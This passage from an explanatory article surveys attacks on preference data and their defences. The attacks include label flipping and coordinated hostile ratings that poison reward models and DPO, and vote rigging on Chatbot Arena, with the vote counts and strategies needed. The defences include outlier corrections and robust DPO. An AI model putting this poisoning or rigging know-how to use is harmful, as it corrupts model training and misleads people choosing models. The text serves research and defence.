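Yang and colleagues also propose a defence for a learner that compares each item with a fixed reference m times and knows that the attacker can alter at most C of those answers. The learner collects enough comparisons to outweigh the false ones and raises each item's average result slightly, so that it doesn't abandon a good item too early. If m is 100 and C is 10, an average of 50% becomes 54.5%. With enough comparisons, the learner finds a nearly optimal policy no matter which answers the attacker alters within the limit.

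In a simulated 11 × 11 grid, the protected learner chose the best action 97.72% of the time under attack, the same as an unprotected learner that was not attacked. This is a weak test of the protection because, under the paper's formulas and settings, the attacker could alter only about 5 million of about 8 trillion comparisons per item, or one in 1.6 million. An unprotected learner might have done just as well with so few false answers.

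### Treating bad labels as outliers

Developers usually don't know who is attacking or how. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume only that most labels are sound and a few are badly wrong. They add a separate correction δᵢ to the reward gap in every comparison:

P(recorded choice) = s(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δᵢ)

where s is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The method fits the reward and the corrections together, and charges a penalty of λ|δᵢ| for each correction so that most of them stay at zero.

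Suppose λ is 0.5 and the current reward puts a labeler's choice 3 points below the rejected response. Without a correction, the model gives that choice a probability of 5%, and the comparison pulls on the reward with a strength of 0.95. The best correction is 3, which raises the probability to 50% and reduces the strength of the pull to 0.5. With the best correction, this strength never exceeds λ for any comparison. A simple formula gives each correction, so the method needs almost no extra computation.

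Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the estimated rewards is at most proportional to

(number of bad labels + number of prompt-response combinations) / number of comparisons

The error therefore vanishes if the share of bad labels keeps shrinking as the dataset grows. If the share stays fixed, some error may remain, as in the results on corruption in multi-agent RLHF.

This guarantee doesn't show that the corrections help. The proof sets λ to 1 on the scale used here. A comparison's pull is always below 1, so any correction would add more to the penalty than it takes off the loss. Every δᵢ is therefore zero, and the method is the same as ordinary fitting with bounded rewards. The evidence that the corrections help comes from the experiments, which used smaller values of λ.

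In one test on simulated robots, the researchers flipped the labels of the clearest comparisons, which is similar to what a hostile labeler might do. A score of 1 means the robot did as well as one trained on the true reward.

| Labels flipped | Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 6.25% | With corrections | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 12.5% | Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
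| 12.5% | With corrections | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| 25% | Ordinary | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 25% | With corrections | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

The corrections helped in eight of the nine cases, although scores varied a lot between runs. Training still failed when a quarter of the labels were false. The gains were larger in some tests where labelers made more random errors. On Ant, for example, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.85 at a medium level of noise.

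Bukharin and colleagues also combined the corrections with DPO and trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on existing human comparisons. With Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge, the corrections raised the win rate against the starting model from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. The method corrected 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons. Claude agreed with the labels of these comparisons less often than with the others, which suggests that many of those labels were mistakes. The method still beat ordinary DPO when the researchers flipped some labels at random, but they didn't test targeted flips on language models.

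*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) describes another defence, which assumes that a share ε of the data is bad and fits the reward to the 1 − ε share that fits best. Like the corrections, it relies on honest comparisons to make the false ones stand out. If every rating that mentions an invented animal comes from the same hostile user, those ratings agree with one another and no others contradict them, so neither method would be likely to treat them as outliers.

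### Making DPO robust to a limited number of flips

A defender can also prepare for the worst case without trying to find the false labels. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use their earlier finding that flipping a label changes DPO's gradient by a fixed amount. They score each comparison by the size of that change, which equals τ times the distance between the two responses' features. Flipping labels can't change the score because it doesn't depend on which response the labeler chose.

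If the attacker can flip at most K labels, the simplest version of the defence deletes the K comparisons with the highest scores and runs DPO on the rest. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight. With N comparisons in total, the guarantee for deletion is that the average gradient differs from that of DPO on the full, honest dataset by at most

(effect of deleting honest data) + K × δ / (N − K)

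where δ is the highest score left after deletion. This holds for any choice of up to K flips. If training also stays within a limited region where the objective curves enough, the final policy stays close to the one that honest data would have produced.

The first term can be larger than the damage the defence prevents. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons and the attacker can flip 100. The hundred highest scores are each 1.8 and the others are each 0.5. Without a defence, the flips can shift the average gradient by at most 100 × 1.8 / 10,000 = 0.018. Deleting the top hundred reduces the attacker's share to about 0.005, but the paper's bound on the effect of the deletion is 0.023, so the total is 0.028.

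As in the example, the guarantee computed from the scores alone always allows more damage than the same flips could do to the gradient of ordinary DPO. The real effect of deletion may be much smaller than its bound, but a defender would need clean labels to measure it. Yang and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't rank the methods, so the comparison with ordinary DPO depends on the experiments.

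The experiment used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped. The metric was KL divergence from the policy that ordinary DPO learns from clean data, so lower is better.

| Attack | Training method | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Flips the highest-scoring comparisons | Ordinary DPO | 0.155 |
| Flips the highest-scoring comparisons | Softer version | 0.064 |
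| Flips the highest-scoring comparisons | Deletion | 0.018 |
| Steers towards a chosen policy | Regularised DPO | 0.1296 |
| Steers towards a chosen policy | Regularised softer version | 0.1232 |
| Steers towards a chosen policy | Regularised deletion | 0.1176 |

The first attack is an ideal case for the defence. The defender knew K, so deletion removed exactly the 48,000 comparisons that the attacker had flipped. The remaining divergence of 0.018 comes only from training on less data. Against the attack with a chosen target, deletion lowered the divergence by only 9.3%, and the softer version lowered it by 4.9%.

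In practice the defender has to guess K. The guarantee fails if the guess is too low, and the defence discards more honest data if the guess is too high. On three datasets, the regularised versions beat ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20–30% of the labels, but at lower rates the defence could do more harm than the attack. Yang and colleagues describe 30% as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common attacks are. Their main tests used log-linear policies on fixed text features, so it is unclear how well deletion would protect a large language model.

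### Moving a model up Chatbot Arena

Hostile ratings can also mislead people who are choosing a model. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site uses all the votes to estimate a Bradley-Terry score for each model and ranks the models by score. A high rank is valuable advertising, so a company or its supporters have a motive to cheat.

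Two papers at the ICML 2025 conference estimated how many votes that would take. Both replayed about 1.7 million past votes offline and added false ones, so neither affected the real ranking. Both considered attackers who can usually identify the anonymous models they are voting on. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) estimated that it would take roughly a thousand votes. Its attacker votes only when the chosen model seems to be one of the two on screen, which is rare because the site has well over a hundred models.

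| Change in rank | False votes | Conversations started |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Models near the bottom of a leaderboard are easier to move because they usually have fewer honest votes, while a popular model's many honest votes can make it hard to move in either direction.

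Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. The difference from the other estimate is larger than it looks, because their vote count corresponds to conversations in the table. Their attacker gains so much because it also votes when the chosen model isn't one of those being compared. In one simulation, a model rose by one place after about 27,000 ordinary new votes, whereas rigging raised it by 15.

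A vote between two models can change a third model's rank because all the scores come from one joint fit. Suppose model T has won 51 of 100 votes against B, and model A has won 52 of 100 against B. T and A have never been compared directly. The Bradley-Terry scores put T ahead of B by log(51/49) = 0.04 and A ahead of B by log(52/48) = 0.08, so A ranks first and T second. Three more votes for B over A cut A's lead over B to log(52/51) = 0.02. T now ranks first, although none of the new votes involved it.

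On a leaderboard with close scores, this gives an attacker many more ways to change the order.

### Countermeasures, and events since

Huang and colleagues told Chatbot Arena about the problem in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that block bots). The January 2025 version of their paper reports Chatbot Arena's statement that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard, though a careful attempt might have gone unnoticed.

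The defences mainly make cheating more expensive. Huang and colleagues estimate that an attack would cost about $440 without any of them. Limiting each account to 100 conversations would raise that cost considerably, because the 45,000 conversations needed to move a model from second to first would require 450 accounts. Requiring a login raises the price of each account, but may also change how honest visitors use the site.

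Checks on voting patterns are less dependable. Huang and colleagues tested one that compares a person's votes with those of ordinary users. It caught attackers who voted at random when their chosen model was absent, but not those who used the public ranking to vote like everyone else. Publishing slightly altered scores made the second group easier to catch but the leaderboard less accurate. Huang and colleagues consider it almost impossible to stop someone with enough money to hire many real people to vote. Min and colleagues tested several defences and concluded that the site needs stronger ones.

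*Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) reports that the platform still monitors patterns in incoming prompts for signs of coordinated voting. If the platform finds false votes, it can remove them and recompute the scores. A developer who finds false ratings after training a model has a harder job, because deleting them doesn't undo their effect on the model.

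An unexpected change of leader on a public leaderboard doesn't necessarily mean that anyone cheated. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the leader. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, this was two votes out of 57,477, in both of which the leading model had lost to a much weaker one. The new leader was another version of GPT-4. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, was much more stable. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 judgements, or 2.7%.

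*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tested strategic voting, strategic choice of prompts and strategic nomination on the platform's data, and found that all three could move models substantially on the leaderboard. Nomination means choosing which models to enter, and it can work even if every vote is honest. Suppose 60% of voters prefer model A to model B. B's developer also enters a slightly worse copy of B, which every voter ranks just below the original. A still wins 60% of its votes, but B now wins 40% against A and 100% against its copy, an average of 70%. If all pairs meet equally often, B gets the highest Bradley-Terry score.

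The paper used a smaller dataset than the full leaderboard's, so changing a model's rank on the full leaderboard would probably take more manipulation. The paper leaves tests on live rankings to future work.

A well-known case of gaming the real leaderboard also involved no false votes, so checks on voters would not have caught it. When Meta released Llama 4, it entered a version that differed from the one the public could use, and that version placed second. Tweakers' *Meta gebruikte aparte versie van Llama 4 om hoog te scoren* reports that, according to the platform, Meta had designed it to produce answers people prefer. Meta acknowledged the difference and had mentioned it in the small print, and the platform had no explicit rule against it.
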